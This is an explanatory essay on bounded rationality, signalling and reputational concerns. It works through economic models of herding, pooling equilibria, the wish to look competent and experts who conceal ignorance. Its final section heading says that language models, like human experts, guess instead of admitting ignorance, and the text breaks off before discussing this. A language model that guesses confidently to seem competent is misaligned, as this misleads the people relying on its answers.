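# Bounded rationality and signalling: why convincing others of one's rationality can differ from being rational

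## Bounded rationality, signalling and what an observer can see

Bounded rationality means deciding with limited time, information and computing power, so thinking itself uses up scarce resources. Signalling, which economists and biologists both study, concerns how observers use visible signs, such as a diploma, a long report or a confident tone, to infer a trait that nobody can see directly. Both subjects apply when someone else rewards the decision-maker. Employers, voters, trading partners and AI systems that grade other AI systems rarely see how good a decision was, so they reward visible signs of a good decision instead. Deciding well and convincing others that one decides well are therefore separate tasks, and they can call for different behaviour.

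A marketing manager, for example, must choose which customers should keep receiving an expensive catalogue. She removes anyone who has bought nothing for nine months, a rule that takes an afternoon to apply and has served the firm well for years. After using the rule to decide, she spends a month preparing a sixty-page report for the board, with a statistical model of purchase histories that produces nearly the same list. The report protects her standing because the board can see the analysis but not how well she picks customers.

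The manager is invented, but rules like hers exist, and how well they work is still debated. In some tests, the nine-month type of rule has sorted active from lapsed customers at least as well as the statistical models. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* covered four kinds of forecast, including who will buy again and when, and found that the models did better. So her rule may be good enough at one firm and not at another. Reluctance to show such a rule seems common. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, writing for Cambridge University Press, asked hundreds of executives at large international companies how often their important professional decisions were, in the end, gut decisions made after a look at the data. The average answer was half. He says these executives would never admit this openly, for fear of blame, and that some hire consultants to justify the choice afterwards.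 The poll was informal, and "gut decision" can mean different things, but the executives had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Good decisions that look careless

Economists long described people as knowing every option, ranking every outcome and computing the best choice. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed a model of choice that requires only the information and computing power that real organisms have. In this model, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. The dividing line, called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. Simon introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" two years after the paper, in his book *Models of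 Man*, as Competition Policy International points out.

One of Simon's examples is somebody selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, though the second is better. But offers may arrive one after another, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. Accepting the first satisfactory offer can then lose the seller very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose one offer comes each day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take the last. The best policy can be found by working backwards. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. That makes waiting for the second day worth $16,250, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below that. This policy gives an average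 sale of $16,953. A seller who simply holds out for $15,000 on both days averages $16,875, only $78 less, without doing these calculations. The aspiration level still has to be sensible, since holding out for $18,000 lowers the average to $16,440. Simon added that the optimal policy requires nearly complete knowledge of the distribution of future offers, which few sellers have.

The saving is far larger in chess. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. Simon tried two middle-game positions, searching only for lines that led to a clearly won position, and needed to examine fewer than a hundred continuations in each.

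Later researchers made the cost of thinking part of the problem to optimise. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of deciding as the method *h*, among those a given brain can actually run, that maximises

$$E[\text{value of the result of } h] - E[\text{cost of running } h].$$

Thinking takes time and mental effort that the person could have spent on other decisions. Simon had doubts about including this in the calculation, because a creature that cannot compute the best choice usually does not know how much it gives up by thinking either. Lieder and Griffiths answer that nobody does this calculation on the spot, because evolution and learning have mostly done it already and left people with rules that take little effort to use. How far this is true of real people is an open question. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational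 humans*, objects that a method for building models keeps turning into the claim that humans are resource-rational, and Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to tell. The definition is useful even if people fall short of it, because it allows the hastier of two decisions to be the better one.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, worked out how much haste the standard allows. Their decision-maker faces two options, say the bridge or the tunnel to the airport. It imagines a few ways the traffic might be, drawing each with the probability that its evidence supports, and takes the route that wins in most of them. How many cases should it imagine? Suppose the better route is right with a probability that may lie anywhere between 50 and 100 percent, all values equally likely. Even unlimited thought then gives the right answer only 75 percent of the time. Suppose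 also that acting takes five seconds and each imagined case takes one. The formula that Vul and colleagues use then gives these figures for ten minutes of deciding:

| Cases imagined per decision | Share right | Decisions made | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 3 | 70% | 75 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 71% | 60 | 43 | 17 |

Imagining one case before deciding supplies two thirds of all the accuracy that thinking can add, and the decision-maker who stops there gets the most decisions right in total. An observer who examines a single decision will still prefer someone who imagines five cases, because that person is right a larger share of the time. An observer who counts mistakes will agree, because the one-case thinker makes twice as many. Yet if a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the one-case thinker finishes ahead, 33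 to 26. With these figures, three cases beat one once a mistake loses about a third more than a right answer gains.

Ignoring information can be right for the same reason. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which the decision-maker attends to the few variables that matter most, fills in default values for the rest, and picks the best action in this simplified picture. Gabaix found that it predicted people's choices better than standard expected-utility theory did. Lieder and Griffiths also cite evidence that people can gather too much information before deciding, contrary to the common complaint that they think too little. In laboratory tasks where subjects judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and earn more by answering both fast and accurately, people gather more evidence than is optimal. The same subtraction applies to using tools. A doctor who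 gets an equally good answer from a checklist or a program with a tenth of the effort has decided better by using it, even if the patient would have been more impressed by seeing the doctor think hard.

Other people's limits are a further reason to stop reasoning early. In a well-known game, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who reasons endlessly and expects the others to do the same will choose 0. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with groups of 14 to 16 people, the average was 35, so the best choice was about 23. A player who chose 0 would have shown the deepest reasoning but lost. More generally, it is rational for a player who expects others to reason only a few steps to stop after a few steps too, according to a study by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler that the Berlin School of Economics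 summarises in *Reasoning About Bounded Reasoning*.

Researchers now apply this way of thinking to software. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) draws on it to address which computations a language model should run and when it should stop deliberating. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) offers a framework for agents that choose their own cognitive resources and must give something up to use them.

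### Decisions, outcomes and trust

Effort is a poor guide to decision quality, which is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known and worked out beforehand. Results help, but a single result can mislead badly. *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents* (van Rooij and de Jaegher, 2013) gives a small example. An agent may act or stay out. Staying out has a payoff of 0. Acting has a payoff of 3 in one of three equally likely states of the world and −2 in each of the others, an average of −1/3, so the agent should stay out. Truthful news then rules out one of the bad states. This raises the average payoff from acting to 1/2, so the agent acts. The remaining bad state turns out to be the real one, and the agent loses 2. An observer who sees only the loss will wrongly conclude that the decision was bad.

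Competence, the ability to make good decisions, also differs from reliability, the disposition to do what a partner counts on even when something else would benefit them more. A gifted accountant can use the same skill to keep perfect books or to embezzle without a trace. Evidence that someone is clever is therefore only part of what an observer needs when looking for a trustworthy partner, and it is sometimes a reason to worry.

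### A credential that separates

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how an observer can learn about a hidden trait. An employer hires people without knowing how productive they are. This hidden trait is called the applicant's *type*. Less able applicants produce 1 and able applicants produce 2. The employer pays each person what it expects that person to produce, so an applicant believed to be able earns 1 more than one believed to be less able. Applicants can buy education up to some level *y*, which adds nothing to their productivity. It costs the less able *y* and the able only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier.

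Suppose the employer believes that anyone with education of at least *y*\* is able and everyone else is not. Applicants will then buy either no education or exactly *y*\*, since any other amount would cost more without raising their wage. A less able applicant earns 1 without education and keeps 2 − *y*\* with it, so will buy none if *y*\* is above 1. An able applicant keeps 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, so will buy it if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types perfectly. At 1.5, a less able applicant who bought the credential would keep 0.5 instead of 1, while an able one keeps 1.25.

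Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*: the types behave differently, the observer learns which is which, and experience keeps confirming the employer's beliefs. Both groups can be worse off than if nobody signalled. If half the applicants are less able and nobody signals, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With the requirement at 1.5, the less able get 1 and the able are left with 1.25, yet no individual gains by behaving differently. The able do better with the credential only if they are scarce enough. If they make up a fifth of applicants, for example, the average wage without signalling is 1.2, which is less than the 1.25 they keep with the credential.

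In a *pooling equilibrium*, both types do the same thing, so the observer learns nothing about who is which. Everyone may skip the credential, or everyone may get it. Suppose again that half the applicants are less able, and that the employer assumes anyone with education below 0.4 is one of them but treats those who reach 0.4 as a random draw from the whole pool. Applicants then earn 1.5 if they reach 0.4 and 1 if they do not. Reaching 0.4 costs the less able 0.4 and the able 0.2, so both types do better by getting the credential, and the employer learns nothing about who is able. Because no one applies without the credential, the employer never sees evidence against its low opinion of people who lack it. Spence concluded that job requirements can be stable even when they convey no information and serve no function.

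Both outcomes assume an observer who uses Bayes' rule to revise beliefs according to how often each type would produce the sign. In the board example, suppose half of all managers are able, and that 80 percent of the able and 40 percent of the rest bring a long analysis. Out of every 100 managers, 40 able ones and 20 others would then bring a long report, so a board that receives one should raise its estimate that the manager is able from one half to two thirds. The estimate would rise to certainty if only able managers wrote such reports and stay at one half if everyone did.

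### Cost, talk and proof

Spence's credential is a *costly signal*. It is informative because faking it would cost less able people more than they would gain, and it stops being informative if that cost falls far enough. Spence thought such costs serve the purpose that reputation serves elsewhere. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest reporting, whereas someone who will return next year has a reason to tell the truth now.

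The statement "I am a careful decision-maker" is *cheap talk*. Anyone can say it freely, whether or not it is true, so it proves nothing. Cheap talk can still be informative. Van Rooij and de Jaegher review the classic result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that it can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests are more closely aligned. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener should ignore cheap talk.

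With *verifiable evidence*, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a seller may be able to prove a product's quality grade, from 1 to 4. A seller with a 4 proves it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 3, so a seller with a 3 proves that, and so on until silence means 1. Buyers who assume the worst about silence therefore always learn the grade. Van Rooij and de Jaegher note that this reasoning weakens if the seller may not know the grade, since silence might then reflect ignorance.

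### When seeming and being come apart

Appearance can differ from quality when two conditions hold. The first is that the observer sees only a proxy, as when the board sees the report but not the decision. The second is that people without the quality can gain by obtaining the proxy. Spence's requirement of 1.5 doesn't meet the second condition, because the less able could buy the credential but would lose by it. His requirement of 0.4 does, and so does a long report that any manager can commission. These two conditions are enough to cause waste. In the pooling case, the employer judges the average applicant correctly, but everyone still pays for a useless credential.

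For the observer to be fooled as well, something else must also fail, usually the observer's own attention or reasoning. Van Rooij and de Jaegher make this point with the agent who could act or stay out. Suppose the truthful news came from an adviser who earns 1 whenever the agent acts, whatever the state. In the state where acting loses 2, the adviser would like to say just enough to make acting look good. But a rational agent who knows the adviser's interest will discount the message, and a rational adviser who foresees this has no reason to send it. Restricting the adviser to true statements does not help him, since the agent then assumes the worst about whatever the adviser left out. Fully rational people who know all this about each other cannot manipulate one another by argument, though in practice people try every day and often succeed.

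Van Rooij and de Jaegher conclude that the standard model assumes too much, and they relax it in three ways. People may misjudge what game the others think they are playing. They may also reason only a few steps, so a speaker one step ahead can exploit a listener who takes words at face value. Crawford later showed that even sophisticated listeners can fall for a lie when they are unsure how sophisticated the speaker is. Finally, wording can affect people's choices. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the experimenters described the same certain result as 400 deaths, 78 percent preferred the gamble.

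An observer who isn't naive can also err, because there is too much to check. Van Rooij and de Jaegher take an example from the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein. A speaker has seen five coin tosses and wants the listener to agree to something. The listener wants to agree only if at least three came up heads, but the speaker can show just two of the tosses. A listener who accepts any two heads goes wrong in 10 of the 32 possible sequences. One who insists on two heads in a row goes wrong in 5, accepting the four sequences that have only two heads, side by side, and rejecting heads-tails-heads-tails-heads. One who accepts either two heads among the first three tosses or heads on both of the last two still goes wrong in 4. A board that has time to read only two of the sixty pages, chosen by the manager, is in much the same position.

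## How the wish to look competent changes decisions

The marketing manager in the catalogue example chose her customers before she wrote her report, so her wish to look competent added a month of work but did not change the decision. But observers often judge the decision itself, and a decision-maker may then choose what they would expect an able person to choose, even when she has reason to think it wrong. Economists call caring about what observers believe about one's ability a *reputational concern*, or career concern. Depending on the circumstances, it can lead people to copy others or contradict them, and to overreact to news or ignore it, and it can also make them work harder.

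Most of the research consists of mathematical models. In these models, a *private signal* is information that only the decision-maker receives, such as a test result or a hunch, unlike a sign such as Spence's diploma, which the observer sees.

### Watching the decision as well as the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) gives a small example of an expert who ignores what she knows. In a medical version, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a disease that half of all patients have. Half of all doctors are good, but nobody, including the doctors themselves, knows which. A good doctor always receives a positive private signal when the disease is present. When it is absent, her signal is noise, as likely to be positive as negative. A bad doctor's signal is noise in both cases. Each doctor wants the hospital to think she is as likely as possible to be good.

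If every doctor follows her private signal, sixteen typical cases turn out like this:

| Decision and patient | Good doctors | Bad doctors | Chance that the doctor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats, patient ill (right) | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Treats, patient healthy (wrong) | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Does not treat, patient healthy (right) | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Does not treat, patient ill (wrong) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the hospital learns only whether each decision was right. Ten of the sixteen decisions are right, an accuracy of 5/8. Good doctors make six of those ten, so after a success the hospital should put the probability that the doctor is good at 3/5. Good doctors also make two of the six wrong decisions, so after a failure the probability should be 1/3. (Prat's preprint gives 2/5, but the probabilities after success and failure, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original 1/2,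 and only 1/3 does that. The argument works with either figure.) Since success looks better than failure, each doctor wants to be right and so follows her private signal, which is correct 2/3 of the time when negative and 3/5 of the time when positive.

Now suppose the hospital also sees whether the doctor treated the patient, and consider a doctor with a negative signal. If she treats, the hospital will put the probability that she is good at 2/3 if the patient was ill and 1/2 if not. If she doesn't treat, it will put that probability at 0 if the patient was ill and 1/2 if not. Treating never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so she treats, although she thinks the patient is twice as likely to be healthy as ill. The hospital can work this out too. The only stable outcomes are pooling ones, in which doctors' decisions don't depend on their private signals. Accuracy falls to 1/2, and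 the hospital no longer learns anything about who is good.

The trouble comes from lopsided skill. Good doctors are better than bad ones only at spotting the disease, so they get positive signals more often, and every doctor wants to appear to have had one. If good doctors were also better at recognising healthy patients, a negative signal would be less embarrassing. Prat derives the exact condition. Let *p* be the prior probability of state 1 (here, that the patient is ill), and let *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>0</sub> be the extra accuracy of good experts in states 1 and 0. Let *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>0</sub> be the shares of all experts who receive a positive signal in each state. Experts whose actions are visible can follow their private signals in equilibrium if and only if

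$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{Q_0}{Q_1}\;\le\;\frac{A_0}{A_1}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-Q_0}{1-Q_1}.$$

In the example, the condition requires the ratio in the middle to lie between 2/3 and 2, but the ratio is 0 because good doctors have no advantage with healthy patients. Changing good doctors' accuracy with healthy patients also changes the limits, and the condition holds once good doctors are right about at least 75 percent of healthy patients.

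When the condition holds, the observer should watch the action, since this reveals more about the expert without harming the decision. When it fails, the observer does better by promising not to look. That promise is hard to keep because, once the expert has decided, the observer always gains by looking, and gains most in exactly those cases where expecting to be watched would have made the expert's decision worse.

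Seeing results more often, by contrast, encourages experts to follow their private signals, because an expert who goes against hers will probably fail. Prat shows that the more often observers see results, the more often they can also see actions without leading experts to ignore their signals. In the medical example, a hospital that always learns the result can look at the decision itself in up to two out of seven cases, chosen at random, and doctors will still follow their signals. If it learns the result only half the time, the limit drops to two in thirteen.

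Prat suggests that real institutions fit this pattern. More than thirty countries have open-government codes, and all allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Swedish citizens have the right to see documents about a decision only after the government has implemented it. In a 1992 comparison by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, American pension funds seemed to earn less than mutual funds, although professionals monitor pension funds closely and ask managers to explain their strategies. Mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The model would predict this result, but the two kinds of fund may differ in many other ways.

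### Copying the last person

In Prat's example the expert acts alone. When several people face the same choice one after another, copying the previous person often looks safest. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, and that this can be rational for managers worried about their standing in the job market.

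One explanation for herding is that people can share the blame. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes a model in which able managers receive the same private signal because they all see part of the same truth, while the signals of less able managers are unrelated noise. Two managers who disagree therefore cannot both be able.

Suppose that half of all managers are able, that able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, and that other managers' signals are right 50 percent of the time. An investment is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The first manager declines to invest, which reveals a bad signal. The second has a good signal, which cancels the first and leaves the odds even. If she invests, observers who expect her to follow her own signal will put the chance that she is able at 53 percent if the investment does well and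 13 percent if it does badly, an average of 33 percent. If she copies the first manager, they will put it at 65 percent if both turn out right and 46 percent if both turn out wrong, an average of 56 percent. She copies the first manager because a mistake harms her reputation much less when they both make it.

Ten years after Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen published a comment under the same title, *Herd Behavior and Investment*. They found that copying does not require this link between able managers' signals, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. The original model assumed that a manager learns nothing about her own ability from her private signal, which is true only at one prior probability, exactly 50 percent in the example. At almost any other value, managers copy one another even if their signals are related only because they all depend on the truth.

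Suppose the investment is 55 percent likely to do well and the other numbers stay the same. A good signal raises the first manager's estimate to 69 percent, and a bad one lowers it to 40 percent. She does best by following her signal in either case, so if she invests, everyone learns that her signal was good. If the second manager then receives a bad signal, the two signals cancel and her estimate returns to 55 percent.

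If observers expected her to follow her signal, they would think her 62 percent likely to be able if her choice turned out right and 29 percent if it turned out wrong. Investing has a 55 percent chance of being right, so their estimate would average 47 percent if she invested and 43 percent if she declined. She therefore invests, but once observers realise that she would do so with either signal, they learn nothing from her decision.

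This may cost the owners money. If a good investment earns 1 and a bad one loses 1.5, investing pays only when the chance of success is above 60 percent. The manager cares about being right more often than not, so she invests whenever the chance is above 50 percent. At 55 percent, she loses the owners 0.125 on average. Including the cases in which her own signal is good, copying reduces the average profit from her decision from 0.29 to 0.24. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that copying is certain to begin in a long enough line of such managers.

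The same authors later studied experts whose reports can take any value on a scale. For example, an analyst's research suggests growth of 6 percent in a country where 2 percent is normal. Because she knows her research is imperfect, she expects about 4 percent. If observers take her report to be her raw finding and judge her by how close it comes to the outcome, she should report 4. If they learn to undo this adjustment, they can again infer her finding from her report, and she again gains by pretending that it was closer to 2 percent.

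Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that under almost any assumptions about what experts know, full honesty breaks down in this way, and experts can credibly convey only part of their information. The analyst may be able to say little more than "above normal" or "below normal". Crawford and Sobel reached a similar result for speakers who want a different decision than their listeners do. Here the analyst has no stake in what anyone does with her forecast, but her wish to look accurate is enough to make it less accurate.

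### Contradicting others and defending one's past

People may also need to disagree with others to look competent. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision-makers with reputational concerns contradict public information too often, including other people's recommendations. Some refuse advice even when it is free. Advisers who care only about getting a good outcome foresee this and distort their recommendations to offset it, which makes the advice worse too. Levy (2000), in *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, obtained the same results without a contest in which people must stand out to win.

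Judges have a further reason to disagree with previous decisions. An appeal shows whether a judge interpreted the law correctly, and she can influence the chance of an appeal through what she decides. *Careerist judges* (Levy, 2005) presents a model in which judges who want to demonstrate their ability contradict previous decisions more than they should.

Whether people copy or contradict others depends partly on how well they know their own ability. According to *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999), managers with no private knowledge of their ability copy others, while those with enough of it contradict them. An able manager who knows her ability has good reason to trust a private signal that conflicts with someone else's choice, and less able managers want to look like her, so they have a reason to contradict others too.

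Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment gives formulas for how much self-knowledge this takes. In the earlier example, the investment has even odds and each manager has a 50 percent chance of being able, but now some managers privately receive encouraging evidence about their ability. If signals are linked only through the truth, the second manager copies the first whenever that evidence leaves an encouraged manager less than 55 percent sure of being able. If able managers all see the same truth, as Scharfstein and Stein assumed, the threshold is 67 percent. Above these thresholds, encouraged managers act on their own signals, but some of the others contradict the first manager against their better judgement, so decisions suffer above the thresholds as well as below them.

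Investment data fit part of this account. CFA Institute (2019) summarises a study in which the mutual funds most inclined to herd earned 2.28 percent a year less than those most inclined to go against the herd. The risk-adjusted gap was between 1.68 and 2.52 percent, and it lasted for up to two years. The managers who went against the herd also tended to show other skills, such as picking stocks well. Skilled managers therefore seem more willing to go against the herd, but they might do so simply because they know more, not because they are thinking about their reputations. The returns alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

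Observers can also compare a person's decisions with her earlier ones. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first she exaggerates her own information, but later she becomes too conservative and will not change course when new information arrives.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the right size for a project varies by about 100 units from one project to the next. Each year a manager receives a new estimate of the right size for her project, with a typical error of 50 units for able managers and 100 for others. An able manager's first adjustment is typically 89 units and a less able manager's is 71, because the able manager can rely more on her estimate. By the second year the able manager is already close to the right size, so her next adjustment is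 typically only 30 units, compared with 41 for the less able manager. Big changes therefore suggest ability in the first year but a lack of it in the second. A manager who wants to look able will overreact at first and then stick to her earlier choice more than the evidence warrants.

Refusing to drop a failing project, which researchers call *escalation*, can have a similar cause. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut proposed in 1989 that managers may carry on to avoid revealing that their original judgement was wrong. Suppose a manager learns privately that finishing a project will cost another 10 million and bring in only 6 million. Stopping saves 4 million but exposes her mistake. With the accuracies used above, observers would then put the chance that she is able at 29 percent. If managers in her position always carry on, observers learn nothing yet and stay at 50 percent.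 She will finish the project if that difference matters more to her than saving the owners 4 million. She may understand that the money already spent is gone, even if her decision looks to an outsider like an irrational attachment to it.

How the wish to look competent changes a decision depends on what observers compare it with. When they compare it with the expected answer or with other people's choices, someone unsure of her ability moves towards the crowd, and someone who knows her ability, or wants to seem to, moves away. Avery and Chevalier's result therefore suggests that people grow bolder as they discover how good they are. When observers compare a decision with the same person's earlier ones, changing it looks like an admission of error, so Prendergast and Stole's manager grows more cautious. A senior fund manager could show both effects, disagreeing with everyone else while refusing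 to revise her own position.

### When customers stay away

In all these cases, advice or management loses some of its value. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a case where reputational concern destroys all of it. The usual example is a car mechanic, here with invented numbers. Half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, but customers can't tell which theirs needs. The right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and not visiting a mechanic is worth 0. Honest mechanics want to do the right repair, while crooked ones always replace the engine.

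If honest mechanics always did what the car needed, customers would come as long as they thought the mechanic was less than two thirds likely to be crooked. But if they start out thinking this 60 percent likely and an honest mechanic replaces an engine that really needs replacing, their suspicion rises to 75 percent and nobody comes back. A tune-up proves he is honest, because crooked mechanics never do one. If he cares enough about future business, he will therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needs. Customers foresee this and expect to lose half a unit from either kind of mechanic, so they stay away, and the honest one cannot prove himself.

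The problem then spreads to mechanics with better reputations. If suspicion is above one half, a single engine replacement would raise it past two thirds, so customers stop coming at one half. An engine replacement would then drive customers away from any mechanic whose suspicion level is above one third, so the limit falls to one third, and by the same reasoning to one fifth, then one ninth, and on towards zero. If the mechanic is patient enough, even a small suspicion can keep all customers away.

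Customers here doubt the mechanic's reliability more than his competence. Most garages stay open, however, and *When is Reputation Bad?* identifies two features shared by the cases where reputation does harm. Customers are free to stay away, and any conduct good enough to attract them runs some risk of looking like that of a bad mechanic. The effect can also disappear if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic always behaves well, regardless of his reputation.

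Ely and Välimäki found that the problem can also be avoided if everyone involved has long-run aims. For example, a taxi company with many cars might accept one needless tune-up to find out whom it can trust. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) reaches a less encouraging conclusion about advisers who may lack expertise. In this model, an uninformed adviser cannot imitate an informed one, and the uninformed adviser's wish for a good reputation never benefits the consumer. If that wish is strong enough, the market can break down completely, even when the consumer has long-run aims.

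### Caution at the top

A good reputation can itself make experts timid. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, consider an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about her. The risky one, if the client goes ahead with it, visibly succeeds or fails. Let *G* be what she gains from the better reputation that follows a success, *L* what she loses after a failure, and *b* any bonus for success. She recommends the risky option when its chance of success is at least

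$$\frac{L}{G+b+L}.$$

To see how this changes with standing, suppose observers expect risky projects to succeed 80 percent of the time when able experts recommend them and 50 percent when others do. For an expert whom they think 50 percent likely to be able, a success raises this to 62 percent and a failure lowers it to 29. Without a bonus, she needs a 65 percent chance of success before she will recommend the risk. For an expert already at 90 percent, a success adds less than 4 points, while a failure takes away almost 12. She needs a 77 percent chance. A bonus for success that she values as much as 3 points of reputation would bring her back to about 65. (The calculation keeps observers' expectations fixed, though in a full equilibrium they would adjust to her caution.)

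The effect requires the damage from failure to grow relative to the gain from success as reputation rises. Lukyanov and Vlasova give examples where this does not happen and the pattern can reverse. They also find that a stricter committee blocks more risky proposals, so fewer are carried out, but does not change the expert's threshold for making them. They assume that safe advice does not affect her reputation. But if able experts recommend risks more often than others do, observers should think slightly less of someone who always gives safe advice, which would make her bolder.

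*Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) presents a companion model that follows the expert over many decisions. The risky option works only if the person who carries it out also makes an effort, as a patient must after surgery. Patients try harder for a surgeon they trust, so when a trusted surgeon's operation fails, the patient is less likely to be at fault and the failure is stronger evidence against the surgeon. As her reputation grows, she becomes choosier about operating, and this effect is stronger the more she cares about the future.

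Both models predict that eminent experts will recommend risks less often, and will succeed more often when they do recommend one. That matches a common impression of senior people, but neither model includes an empirical test of it. A test would have to separate the surgeon's caution from her patients' extra effort, since both raise her success rate.

### When the wish to look competent helps

Employers often rely on reputation to get people to work. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) gives the standard model. Each year's output is the sum of a manager's ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total and base next year's pay on the ability they infer from it, so she has a reason to work harder to look more able. Employers anticipate this and subtract the effort they expect from her output when they estimate her ability. In equilibrium she fools nobody, but she still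 has to work that hard because employers would mistake lower effort for lower ability.

This incentive weakens as employers get to know her. If they are initially as uncertain about her ability as about luck, the first year's output has a weight of one half in their estimate, but the tenth year's has a weight of only one eleventh. Her effort eventually falls to zero if her ability is fixed, but settles at a positive level if her ability keeps changing, because employers then never stop learning about it. In the simplest version of the model, this level is efficient if she values future pay as much as present pay.

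When a manager values future pay less than present pay, her effort depends on how fast her ability changes. Suppose she values next year's pay at 90 percent of this year's, and the cost of effort rises with its square. If the yearly changes in her ability have the same variance as luck, her effort settles at 85 percent of the efficient level. If their variance is a hundredth of that of luck, it settles at 46 percent. Young managers may well work too hard, since employers know least about them. The effort also need not be useful. Holmstrom compares it with the work students do for grades that have no productive value.

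Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2005) tested this mechanism in *An experimental test of career concerns*, a laboratory experiment in Bonn with 84 people, most of them students. In each group, three people played managers and four played firms for twelve rounds. Each round, every manager had a random ability between 0 and 19, which she did not know, and chose an effort between 0 and 19, with higher effort costing her more. Before offering wages, firms in half of the groups saw only the sum of ability and effort, while firms in the other half saw ability separately. Firms earned money only from ability, so effort produced nothing of value, and managers whose ability was visible had no selfish reason to make any.

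Effort averaged 8.13 when ability was hidden and 4.19 when it was visible, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Managers chose zero effort in 17 percent of cases with hidden ability and 46 percent with visible ability. Firms had a fair idea of how much effort managers made when ability was hidden, estimating the average afterwards at 9.88. In those groups wages rose about equally with effort and with ability, whereas firms that could see ability ignored effort when setting wages. Firms lost a little money in both versions, partly because the firm most optimistic about a manager tended to hire her.

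The experiment shows that people will work to influence what others think of their ability, even when the others understand what they are doing. It does not show that employers benefit, because the design ruled that out. Effort was 4.19 when ability was visible, which suggests that something other than reputation affected it. The cause was probably mistakes, as effort fell to about 3 by the end.

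An earlier experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka, in which effort did benefit firms, found the opposite. First-period effort was 3.56 when ability was hidden and 5.50 when it was visible. Koch and colleagues think this is because firms in that experiment also paid a wage before managers chose their effort. Managers could reward a generous wage with hard work, and they had more reason to do so when firms could see their effort. If this explanation is right, an employer may have to choose between hiding ability, which encourages people to look able, and showing effort, which encourages them to look cooperative.

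A long enough time horizon can also keep experts' biases in check, even when the same experts would distort a single decision, according to work by Nicolas Klein and Tymofiy Mylovanov that Lukyanov and Vlasova cite.

Reputational concern can even make people reveal information they would otherwise keep to themselves. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention this possibility in their comment, and an adapted version of the investment example shows it. Suppose the investment has a 45 percent chance of earning 1.5 and otherwise loses 1. It is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 40 percent. The first investor has a good signal and invests. The second has a bad one, which brings the chance back to 45 percent. If she is investing her own money, she goes ahead, as she would have done with a good signal, so the people after her learn nothing from her choice. A manager who mainly wants to be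 right declines, because failure is more likely than success. She gives up 0.125 on average, but everyone after her now knows about the bad signal.

The advantage disappears if the first investor declines. The chance of success is then 31 percent before the second investor considers her own signal. Someone investing her own money would still act on that signal, because a good one would bring the chance back up to 45 percent, but the manager would decline whether her signal was good or bad.

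## Why experts and language models guess instead of admitting ignorance

The experts discussed so far nearly always had some private information to use or ignore. Often an expert has none, and the most useful thing she can say is "I don't know", but she may lose work by saying so. The basketball executive Daryl Morey told the writer Michael Lewis that interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey found him not certain enough in his opinions. When he said this was because he wasn't certain, they replied that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure.

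Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, quote this exchange and explain it with a model. An expert is either good or bad, and knows which. The client's question may be unanswerable, because the data that would settle it may not exist. A good expert learns the answer if there is one to be found, and otherwise learns that nobody could know. A bad expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. The client hears what the expert says, makes a decision and then judges how likely the expert is to be good. The expert wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

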